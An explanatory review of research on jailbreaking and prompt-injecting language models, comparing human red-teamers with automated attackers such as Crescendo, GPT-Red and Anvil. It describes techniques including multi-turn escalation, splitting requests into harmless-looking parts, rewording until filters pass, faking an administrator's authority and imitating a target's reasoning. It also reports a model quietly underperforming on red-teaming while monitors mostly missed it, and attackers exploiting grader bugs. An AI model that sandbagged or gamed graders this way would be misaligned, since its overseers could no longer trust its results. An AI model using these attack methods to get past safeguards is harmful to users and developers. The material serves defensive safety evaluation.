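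## Why multi-turn human attacks got through where automated ones failed

In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI and the University of California, Berkeley, asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defended models through an ordinary chat window (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). The developers of these defences had reported success rates below 10% for automated attacks, but the red-teamers got forbidden answers to more than half of the requests on every model. They could build up an attack over a whole conversation, which the later contest run by Nasr and colleagues did not allow.

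### The 2024 experiment

All four defences retrain the same model, Llama 3 8B. The table gives success rates on 240 requests from *HarmBench*. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of six automated attacks broke it.

| Defence | What the training does | People | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | Disrupts the model's processing when it begins to produce harmful content | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
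| LAT | Teaches the model to withstand disturbances of its internal activations | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | Teaches the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | Commercial model that also uses circuit breakers | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request. If they got only part of the answer, a second red-teamer started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected a supposed success, a third red-teamer started from scratch. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The automated attacks were Greedy Coordinate Gradient, AutoPrompt, PAIR and three other methods that write or mutate readable prompts, all run with HarmBench's default settings.

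On the three open models, the human red-teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the combined automated attacks. CYGNET is closed, so Li and colleagues took its automated results from its developers' paper and warn against comparing them directly with the human rate. Human and automated attacks alike counted as successes only if GPT-4o and at least one human reviewer classified them as successful, so lenient judging of the human attacks doesn't explain the gap.

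The team also attacked a model that had undergone unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove selected knowledge, in this case about dangerous biology. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so they spent 240 hours on 43 questions. They recovered answers to about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined. The training had evidently hidden at least part of the knowledge without removing it.

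Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, with 2,912 messages from the red-teamers, about five per conversation. They left out the models' replies and the most sensitive topics. Later researchers have used this dataset to find out what made the attacks work. The success rates are now mainly of historical interest because the targets were small models from 2024.

### What else differed

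People could send many messages in one conversation, but each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. The experiment therefore changed both the attacker and the form of the attack, and either could explain the gap in success rates. People could also choose among three settings for the model's randomness, and up to three people could try each request. The automated attacks had an advantage too, since two of the six could use the model's weights. Li and colleagues say that the results are not a one-to-one comparison. Crescendo, an automated attack that holds conversations, would have allowed a closer comparison, but its code was not yet public.

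About 91.6% of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one message. This is weaker evidence than it seems that spreading an attack over several messages helps it succeed, because the figure also counts attacks in which a person was refused and tried again in the same conversation.

The other 8.4% give a rough estimate of how often people succeeded with a single message. If that share was the same for every defence, single messages succeeded on about 4% of all requests against RR, 6% against LAT and 7% against DERTA. The six automated attacks combined did better against all three. The estimate understates what the red-teamers could do with one message, since they had no reason to aim for that, but it gives no sign that people did better overall simply because they write better prompts.

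### Safety training on single messages

Refusal training often uses exchanges with only one request and one answer. A model trained this way may not recognise a harmful request at the end of a long conversation.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested this on the RR model in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the forbidden request, building on the model's answers. An attacker model ran each conversation and could send up to ten messages, with ten chances to withdraw a message and try another. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of runs on the ordinary Llama 3 8B and in 54.2% on the RR version, a drop of only ten points. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of only 3.8% for single-message attacks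 that were new to the model.

To look for the reason inside the models, the team then trained a small classifier to tell harmful answers from harmless ones by the model's internal activations, using only single-message examples. It was right more than 99% of the time on new examples of the same kind. They applied it to the final, harmful answers from five successful Crescendo conversations. As they included more of the preceding conversation in the model's input, the classifier marked a smaller share of the same answer as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came from adding just one earlier exchange.

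This suggests that circuit breakers fail here because they react to the internal activity that goes with harmful answers to single requests, and a conversation changes that activity. But five conversations are a small sample, and the classifier may have detected some other difference between long and short inputs.

### Requests split into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless, so a filter that checks one message at a time has nothing to block. If the attacker puts each part into a separate session and combines the answers afterwards, even a filter that checks whole conversations may not detect the purpose.

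Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 multi-turn attack methods and ran controlled tests on some of them. They note that carefully planned attacks also tend to be longer, so earlier studies could not separate the effects of planning and length. In their tests, success depended more on how the attack arranged the harmful purpose across messages than on matched increases in conversation length or number of queries. The tests covered only attacks within one conversation, so they don't show how well splitting an attack across sessions works.

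The Microsoft experiment also supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the gradual lead-up with an open statement of the goal, the classifier marked much more of the same final answer as harmful. But splitting can't explain every human success. The 2024 red-teamers found a tactic of this kind effective against all four defences, but plainly asking for the forbidden content also sometimes worked on all four.

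### Consistency with earlier replies

A person who has agreed to a small favour is more likely to agree to a larger one. Several attacks, including one named Foot-in-the-Door after the sales technique, are based on the assumption that language models behave similarly. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* offers some support for this, finding that models which had given one harmful answer could often be led to answer follow-up questions too.

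But *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) also describes cases in which a model refused a first request and then complied with a second. A model that stuck to its earlier replies would have refused again.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues tested more directly whether models give special weight to their own words. They pasted a whole Crescendo conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. If the idea were right, this should have weakened the attack, because the model no longer had any sign that it had written the replies. The internal activity was nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. In a second test, the researchers stopped the model from drawing on its earlier replies. The classifier's harm score for the final answer then rose in some conversations but changed little in others. The replies can therefore help an attack by supplying harmless context,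 but a tendency to stay consistent seems to explain little of the attack's success.

### Attacks replayed without the conversation

Researchers could use the published dataset to test whether the human attacks needed several messages. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to turn each of the 537 conversations into a single message that listed the red-teamer's messages in order and left out the model's replies. They ran the original conversations and three formats of the single message on four other models, and scored the answers with the StrongREJECT judge of Souly and colleagues.

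Using a single message instead of the conversation changed the success rate by between −7.8 and +14.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the format. On GPT-4o, the conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time and the three single-message formats between 68.2% and 85.8%. The best of the three formats beat the conversation on every model, but that comparison gives the single message three attempts and the conversation only one.

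The replay also puts the conversations at a disadvantage, because the red-teamers wrote their messages in response to a different model's replies. The single messages also sometimes drew poorer answers. On GPT-4o Mini, the share of answers with the highest possible score fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. Still, most of these attacks evidently worked without any back-and-forth once someone had found them.

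*Automating Deception* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, November 2025) compared attacks with and without the earlier messages. GPT-5 filled in templates to produce 1,500 scripts of five messages each, which open with general questions, establish an innocent reason for asking, and end with the harmful request. The researchers sent the last message to seven models, once after the other four and once alone. Because the scripts are fixed and each gets one attempt, neither feedback nor extra attempts can explain a difference between the two. The table gives results for the 1,000 scripts about illegal activities.

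| Target | Last message alone | After the four earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The earlier messages made a large difference on the OpenAI models in the table and almost none on the other two. But on the 500 scripts about offensive content, they lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 73.8% to 66.0%. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreed with people on 98% of answers, but about one in nine of the successes it reported was false. That is too few to explain a 32-point gap.

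These results fit with those of Ha and colleagues, who kept the content of the earlier messages and removed only the exchange of turns. On some models, the context from the earlier messages matters a good deal, but sending them one at a time matters much less.

An attack may not even need all of that context. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) replayed only the last few messages of successful automated conversations in a new session, where the target wrote fresh replies. The shortest ending that reached the same score as the whole conversation contained, on average, about half of the messages. Among two-message attacks by the program X-Teaming, the last message alone was enough in about 54% of cases. Because they tried several lengths, some short endings may have succeeded by luck. Nellessen and Kachman had similarly found that their attacker shifted to short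 commands even when it could send three messages.

Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may still have needed the early messages to discover the later ones. Replaying a finished attack shows what it needs to work but doesn't show how the attacker found it.

### Feedback from each reply

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, separates learning across attempts from multi-turn conversation. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacker model controls part of the text that a target model reads, such as a vendor's email, and has up to 15 rounds to make the target break a rule. The attacker keeps its past attempts, the replies and the results, but the target starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. A program checks the target's output.

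Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target in a total of 945 contests. In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, it had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and it was still rising. The rise could come from feedback or from having 15 attempts, but not from conversation, because the target retained nothing between rounds.

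A smaller experiment separates these two causes. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests with its history and never succeeded without it, although it had the same 15 attempts. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful, because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves a clear difference of 11 against 0. Opus achieved 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 only two, though each attacked in half of the contests, so feedback may do little for an attacker that handles it badly.

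The experiment covers only three scenarios. An attacker that can't see its past attempts may also repeat itself, so part of the benefit of seeing them may come from greater variety. Jain and colleagues designed their scenarios so that attacks could emerge over several rounds, which helps explain why so few succeeded immediately. PAIR, by contrast, found most of its jailbreaks within two prompts.

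Comments by the 2024 red-teamers show how people use feedback. The RR model produced gibberish whenever certain terms came up, and one such reply ruined the rest of the conversation. Some red-teamers worked out which terms had this effect and avoided them in a new conversation. A program limited to one fixed message could not have used what they learned from the failed conversation.

In the benchmark, attacks succeeded in 17 of 54 contests when the target could remember earlier rounds and in 31 of 54 when it could not. Almost all of the difference came from one scenario, where memory reduced successes from 13 to 1, while in the other two combined they fell only from 18 to 16. The target's memory clearly didn't help the attacker here, whereas the earlier messages in Kumarappan and Mujoo's scripts helped a great deal on some models.

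The difference is probably in the target's conversation history. A scripted attack starts with harmless messages, while an attacker that keeps trying fills the history with failed attacks. Wei and colleagues found that these failures hinder later attempts. When X-Teaming had failed after five messages, they gave it five more. Continuing the same conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six models. Returning to the most promising point and keeping only the messages needed to reach it raised the rate by 17.4 points, although finding those messages took extra calls to the target.

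### More attempts

Repeated tries raise any attack's success rate, so a ten-message conversation could look powerful merely because it gives the attacker ten tries. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares multi-turn attacks with repeated single-turn ones.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much several multi-turn attacks depend on their budgets. It first ran each attack much as its developers intended, with up to 50 exchanges, and then limited all of them to ten exchanges with no restarts. On GPT-5, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo's hardly changed, going from 24.1% to 24.8%. Much of X-Teaming's success therefore came from starting over with new plans, whereas Crescendo didn't depend on a large budget.

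Another test compared two ways of varying the attacks. One ran Crescendo's message writer repeatedly with a single fixed strategy and high randomness. The other ran X-Teaming's message writer with a different planned strategy each time. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the planned strategies eventually caught up, so repeated sampling can replace elaborate planning. But both methods used multi-turn conversations, so the test doesn't show that repeated single messages would work as well.

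*MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single messages on the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt of each per goal, and the conversations exposed more failures. This is evidence against the view that multi-turn attacks do better only because they get more tries. It isn't decisive, because a different program wrote the single messages, which may have been weaker attacks.

The number of attempts alone can't explain the 2024 result either, because Greedy Coordinate Gradient makes far more attempts than a person can in half an hour. Its attempts are small variations of one idea, whereas a person can drop an approach after two refusals and try something unrelated.

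### How far automated conversations closed the gap

Several programs now automate multi-turn attacks. Crescendo escalates its requests step by step. GOAT uses an attacker model that revises its strategy after failed attempts. X-Teaming divides the work among several models that plan the attack, carry it out, check the results and rewrite failed messages.

Crescendo's developers reported success rates of 98% on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro, which would leave people little room to do better. These rates depend heavily on the attack's budget and on the judge. *MT-JailBench* compared five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's own budget and judge, then with every attack limited to ten exchanges and three judges having to agree that it had succeeded. The comparison left out GOAT but included Foot-in-the-Door, Chain of Attack, which adjusts its planned conversation as it goes,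 and ActorBreaker, which approaches the topic through related people or things.

| Attack | GPT-4o, own conditions | GPT-4o, equal conditions | GPT-5, own conditions | GPT-5, equal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
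| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

Foot-in-the-Door lost most of its apparent success under stricter scoring because its own judge was lenient. Requiring three judges to agree probably discards some real jailbreaks, so the stricter figures are lower bounds. The two attacks that did best under equal conditions both base each message on the target's last reply, which fits the evidence on feedback. An attack that combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's way of repairing and restarting conversations beat both originals on 19 of 21 models.

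Newer models vary widely in their vulnerability to automated multi-turn attacks. In the October 2026 tests by Wei and colleagues, X-Teaming succeeded within five messages on 80.5% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B, 46.5% to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13.8% to GPT-5.6 Luna. With five more messages and the shortened history, the rates rose to 95.6%, 63.5% and 33.9%. The study included no human attackers, so it can't show whether people still outperform automated attacks on these models.

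### Which causes the evidence supports

Both people and automated Crescendo attacked the RR model, which allows a rough comparison. People succeeded on 51.7% of requests and Crescendo in 54.2% of runs, while the six single-message attacks together reached 8.3%. These figures are not fully comparable, because Crescendo faced only ten requests and Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues found that its automatic scorer didn't always match their own judgment of what counts as a success. If they were, allowing a conversation would account for the whole gap between the human and single-message attacks on this model, and having human attackers would make no difference.

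Results on Llama 3 8B suggest that people kept some advantage over automated attacks. The best attack in *MT-JailBench* succeeded on 59.5% of requests against the undefended model, with up to 50 exchanges and all three judges required to agree. People had reached 75.4% against the version hardened with LAT and 87.9% against the one hardened with DERTA. The judges and requests differed here too, and up to three people had tried each request, so human skill may not explain all of the difference.

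The best-supported explanations are that safety training on single messages fails to carry over to conversations, and that attackers can use feedback to adjust their approach. Attackers exploit the gap in training by spreading a harmful purpose over several messages. Extra attempts help, but mainly when they differ from one another. There is only weak evidence that models comply in order to stay consistent with their earlier replies.

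Human invention is the hardest cause to measure, because programs soon copy what people invent. Crescendo, for example, automates a strategy that people can also carry out by hand. The red-teamers of 2024 improvised in ways that no fixed strategy covers. When a trick that had worked well on CYGNET failed on LAT, one of them came up with a replacement. Another had a second language model write a fake scholarly article to mislead the target. People don't always need a conversation, since they also broke every scenario in the contest of Nasr and colleagues with single planted texts. Isolating invention would require giving people and a program the same target, number of messages, feedback and judge. Li and colleagues proposed part of this experiment in 2024, which was to limit red-teamers to a single message.

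## Company tests of 2026 in which automated attackers beat humans

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built an automated attacker, compared it with human red-teamers and reported that it did far better. In July, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, which it had trained mainly for prompt injection. In November, Anthropic presented Anvil, which looks for jailbreaks and can hold long conversations with a guarded model, so it competes with people on the kind of attack where they did best in 2024.

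### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and its targets improve by competing with each other. *GPT-Red* describes a round of training roughly as follows:

1. The software picks a task, a defending model and a harmful goal, for example sending a secret key to an outside website.
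2. It opens one place in the task to the attacker, usually the result of a single tool call.
3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, reads the results and revises its text.
4. GPT-Red submits a final attack. If the attack breaks the rules of the scenario, the reward is zero.
5. The defender carries on with its task and meets the final attack on the way.
6. Training adjusts the weights of both models according to their rewards.

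GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack produces the intended behavior in the defender. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task. If it were rewarded only for resisting, it could learn to block attacks by ignoring everything it reads, which would make it useless.

OpenAI built most of the scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models in ordinary skills, such as web research, programming and handling email.

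| Scenario | What GPT-Red may write | What earns it a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | One message that ranks below the instructions under attack | The defender breaks one of those instructions |
| Indirect injection | One tool result, or a few ordinary files | The defender carries out the planted goal |
| Image injection | One image in a web page, screenshot or document | The defender carries out the planted goal |
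| Jailbreak | The user's side of a conversation | The answer comes close to the most harmful one possible |

A mix of programs and language models rejects invalid attacks. In the jailbreak scenarios, an attack does not count if the user supplies the forbidden content and asks only for a translation, because the defender then adds nothing harmful. But one program mistakenly counted Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, and an attacker exploited this by asking for a reply in Chinese. OpenAI's researchers say such tricks are common among their attacker models, so some of the successes on direct injections are probably false.

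The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published run of its kind for safety. Slingshot, by comparison, took 156 GPU-hours.

Like earlier trained attackers, OpenAI's attacker settled on a narrow class of tricks when it trained against a single defender. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders at once, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had begun to target each model's particular weaknesses. Attackers did worse on unfamiliar models when the defenders they trained against did not also improve.

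One of GPT-Red's most effective methods is to plant text that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-Red began using this method only late in training, after simpler ones had stopped working. The researchers describe it as new when they found it, but contestants in the 2025 agent contest had already imitated models' reasoning, so at most GPT-Red's particular version was new.

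### The contest replica

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of a public prompt-injection contest from late 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues have described. GPT-Red had not trained on the contest's scenarios or goals. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, the attacker succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The paper describes the measure as an average attack success rate, so the human figure may not mean that people together failed on 87% of the scenarios. If it is an average over individual attacks, it is a poor guide to the best that people managed on each scenario. In the 2025 contest on agents, the average was almost the same, at 12.7%, yet people broke every model on every type of behaviour. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of success, about thirteen attacks per scenario would also be enough to succeed on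 84% of scenarios. Some scenarios are harder than others, so the number of attacks needed would be higher, but a contest can easily supply that many.

The researchers also gave the same scenarios to an ordinary GPT-5.5 with instructions to attack. It did about as well as the average person when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of trial attacks. A good part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore came from trying and revising attacks during the test, and the rest came from its training.

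GPT-Red may well also have trained against the target, GPT-5.1, before the test, since its training opponents included earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. Wen and colleagues found that each of their trained attackers did best on the model it had trained against. During training, GPT-Red also often saw the probabilities the defender gave to its tokens, which ordinary users of a finished product don't see.

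The target in the replica was a model without the monitoring and other safeguards that surround OpenAI's products. OpenAI's researchers note that attacks therefore succeed more often than they would for a real attacker. They also write that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red never considers.

### Tests on working agents

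OpenAI also tested GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 against Codex, its coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. In each of ten scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent leak private data. It could choose which scenario to work on next and use what it had learned in the others. OpenAI ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but both attackers worked under the same conditions, so this test is clearer evidence that GPT-Red's training helped than the contest replica is that GPT-Red outperforms people.

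The other target was an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers over Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It had to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live machine by attaching false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

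This result is a valid lower bound on the vulnerability of one live system, and it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real one. It doesn't show an advantage over people, since no people attacked the machine for comparison and people have long used false claims of authority to trick each other.

GPT-Red's results are much weaker evidence about long conversations. *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a news summary, reports OpenAI as conceding that multi-turn and image attacks still need people. OpenAI's own publications are more cautious. In the paper, OpenAI says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and that it plans to extend GPT-Red in these areas. In the announcement, it says that human and third-party red-teaming will continue alongside GPT-Red. Neither publication compares people with GPT-Red on multi-turn jailbreaks, so the 84%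 figure doesn't show which is better at them.

### How Anvil searches

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's results, describes Anvil as a set of independent Claude sessions that attack a target in parallel. Each session sends requests, reads the replies and changes its approach. Researchers can supply starting ideas, such as spreading a request over several messages or writing in a foreign language. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general ability to reason and act, which puts it closer to PAIR and TAP than to GPT-Red.

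In tests on hacking tasks, Anvil mostly used two approaches. It split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, or it reworded or translated one request until the filter let it through and then moved on to the next part. More than 84% of its sessions contained at least five such rewordings in a row. A person could do the same, but few would have the patience to keep it up for thousands of messages.

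Better tools seem to have helped Anvil a great deal. Anthropic's previous automated attacker could return to an earlier point in a conversation, but it had no tools for probing the filters' scores or exploring complex strategies. It completed 75 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anvil completed 118 with a similar budget. Anvil also usually did better when it ran on a more capable Claude model. Panfilov and colleagues found a similar pattern for simpler attackers.

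The attacking Claude model has to run without its usual safeguards. When Anthropic switched them on, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% at the first request, so an outsider with an ordinary Claude account could not run Anvil in this form. Blocked sessions show up in the log, but Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports a less visible failure in which a model underperformed on red-teaming without refusing and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A tester who used such a model as the attacker could mistake a weak target for a robust one.

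### Anvil against bounty hunters and experts

Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas. All the targets had classifiers, the kind of filter that bounty hunters had been attacking since 2024.

| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: eight questions, three generations of classifiers | Less severe jailbreak in 23 of 24 combinations, equal in one | More severe jailbreak in 23 of 24 combinations, equal in one |
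| Hacking: six tasks, four guarded systems | 11 successes reported in 22 combinations, two under Anthropic's strict rule | Success in all 24 combinations, the first after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

The biology comparison bears most directly on tightness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of having an internal method that would match or exceed what all its bounty participants together could find, a much harder standard than the average person's score. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October, after comparing the new system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers that had run from 20 April to 11 September.

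People had found these classifiers very hard to get past. As 智东西 reports, the participants in one bounty worked a combined 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil found jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information within 24 to 48 hours of elapsed time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since ten parallel sessions running for 48 hours would total 480 hours. But Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so the number of requests alone doesn't explain its lead.

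Anthropic also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work on several questions after small changes. It compared the two best candidates found by humans in the latest bounty with three found by Anvil. Anvil's were more severe on average, and the most severe of the five was also Anvil's. The sample is small, but a worst-case estimate depends on the strongest template.

### When people used a second model

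In the hacking tests, the target had to complete an attack in a simulated environment, for instance by exploiting an old software flaw, without setting off its classifiers. Giving dangerous information was not enough. Outside expert teams tried 22 of the 24 combinations and reported success in 11. Anthropic reviewed their records and rejected nine of the 11 because the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run part of the attack. Under Anthropic's strict rule, the guarded target has to carry out every step itself.

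The strict rule makes sense for someone who wants to know what the guarded model can be made to do. Without it, a tester might credit the target with work that an unguarded model did. But a real criminal can use more than one model, and the experts' nine disputed successes are evidence about that threat. Anvil did better than people under either rule. It succeeded in all 24 combinations, while people succeeded in 50% of the combinations they tried under the loose rule and 9% under the strict one.

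A completed hacking task is also easy to verify. In ExploitGym, for example, one of the wider set of benchmarks Anthropic tested Anvil on, the target has to read a protected marker.

On the hardest of those benchmarks, Anvil needed about 2,800 messages per task to get Opus 5 to complete the attack with its safeguards on. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The safeguards multiplied the number of messages needed by up to 28, which gives a company that monitors its traffic many more chances to notice the attacker.

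### The 435 requests

In the third area, the attacker had to make a model reveal reasoning that its developer hides from users. A leak counted as substantial if it was complete enough to pass a set threshold. The most quoted figure from Anvil's tests, about 235, comes from this area and is 102,200 divided by 435.

The ratio is a weak measure of skill. It compares each side's first success, which can come early by luck. The human experts took just over 27 hours to find their first leak, which would mean about one request per second. That is too fast to type by hand, so they must have used scripts to send requests in bulk. Anvil used more reasoning per request, which a count of requests doesn't measure.

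A later count is more informative because one lucky request can't explain it. By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the people needed for their first leak, it had found successful attacks on at least 38 of 76 tasks. Over the whole campaign, the people sent about 2.04 million requests and Anvil about 132,000. Anvil's worst leak was about as severe as the people's, but no worse, so it reached a similar bound on worst-case vulnerability with far fewer requests.

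### What each side brought to the comparison

Anthropic's staff designed Anvil, ran the bounties and published the comparison, and the company had a public goal that depended on the result. In biology, the result also depends on how severe each answer was, which is harder to grade than whether a hacking task was completed. The 23 of 24 result would be more convincing if a panel of outside experts graded the answers without knowing which came from people.

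The automated attacker also used a model without safeguards and tools for probing the filters' scores, and its builders worked for the company that made the filters. A bounty hunter usually learns only whether a message got through. These advantages make it harder to say whether Claude is a better attacker than a person with the same tools, but they don't weaken the lower bound on vulnerability as long as the final attack uses only messages that an ordinary user could send.

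Researchers could also give Anvil well-known human tricks as starting points, such as splitting a request across several messages or switching languages. The human participants had access to the same published tricks, but many would have had to learn them first. Bounty hunters also had reason to give up on hard targets, whereas Anvil keeps going until its budget runs out.

Anthropic's comparison of strategies shows most clearly what people still contributed. Researchers sampled both sides' attacks from the biology tests, and Claude sorted the samples into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. Anvil scored higher on average with 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The six that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used.

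People tried more strategies than Anvil, 48 to 36, but Anvil usually got better results from each. The counts depend on the samples and on how finely Claude divided the strategies, and a crowd naturally has more ideas than one system. Still, the difference fits what happened in 2024, when red-teamers improvised new tricks after the old ones had failed. By 2026, an automated attacker with inside access could turn known tricks into severe jailbreaks better than the crowd Anthropic had recruited.

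### How an attacker goes stale

OpenAI built GPT-Red partly to make its later models safer. Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to write attacks and trained GPT-5.6 to resist them. In its announcement of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one model in that family, now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is an improvement, but the figure is a poor estimate of how vulnerable the model still is.

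Let x_A be an attack that GPT-Red tends to write. Before the training, x_A made the target misbehave with a high probability s(x_A), which gave a useful lower bound on V. The training pushes s(x_A) towards zero, so the bound V ≥ s(x_A) still holds but is barely informative. Another attack, x_B, which GPT-Red seldom writes, may work as well as before. GPT-Red is now a poorer guide to the worst case, because its success rate can fall much faster than the worst case does.

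Athalye and colleagues had insisted that the attacker must move after the defender, but in this test the defender moved last. Although GPT-Red could still try out and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, its weights came from training against older models.

In OpenAI's self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to block its current strategy, and rose again once the attacker found a new one. A tester who stopped during one of the dips would have underestimated the defender's vulnerability.

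GPT-5.6's measured vulnerability also depends on the test. On the contest replica, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%. OpenAI had also kept the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, and whole sets of tasks, out of GPT-5.6's training. *GPT-Red* reports that in these harder tests GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the failures are mislabelled cases, but a failure rate of 11% or more is still over 200 times higher than 0.05%.

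The 0.05% is an average over single attempts. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts, each with that chance of success, would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the late-2025 contest, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. But these were static attacks by people who had never seen GPT-5.6.

The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained has since shown how much such tests can miss. It broke GPT-5.6-Luna in most of their cases and GPT-5.6-Terra in nearly half. Both models are in the same family as Sol, but the results don't give Sol's failure rate, and the cases differ from OpenAI's. But if OpenAI gave all three models similar training against GPT-Red, that training left many weaknesses for a different attacker to find.

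GPT-Red also found prompt injections that copy themselves, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read one of these injections copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI plans to train future models against this attack, which will make the current versions of it less informative as tests of those models.

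Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning allows a direct comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks. As its engineers improved the classifiers, the share of replayed attacks that got past them fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil, which could adapt, still got through, but needed more requests. 智东西 gives the number of requests it took for half of the sessions to produce a substantial leak:

| Target | Earlier classifiers | Current classifiers |
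|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |

Almost none of the replayed attacks succeeded against the new classifiers, and an attacker that adapts had to do roughly three times as much work. Both results are improvements, but only the second test shows that a determined attacker could still succeed.

Anthropic also measured the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning in real traffic. It fell from 33.8% to 0% on Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5. Other safeguards had also changed, so these drops can't be attributed to Anvil alone, and real users' attempts are not a random sample of possible attacks. Even so, the 8.1% rate is a reason not to rely on the 0.4% figure.

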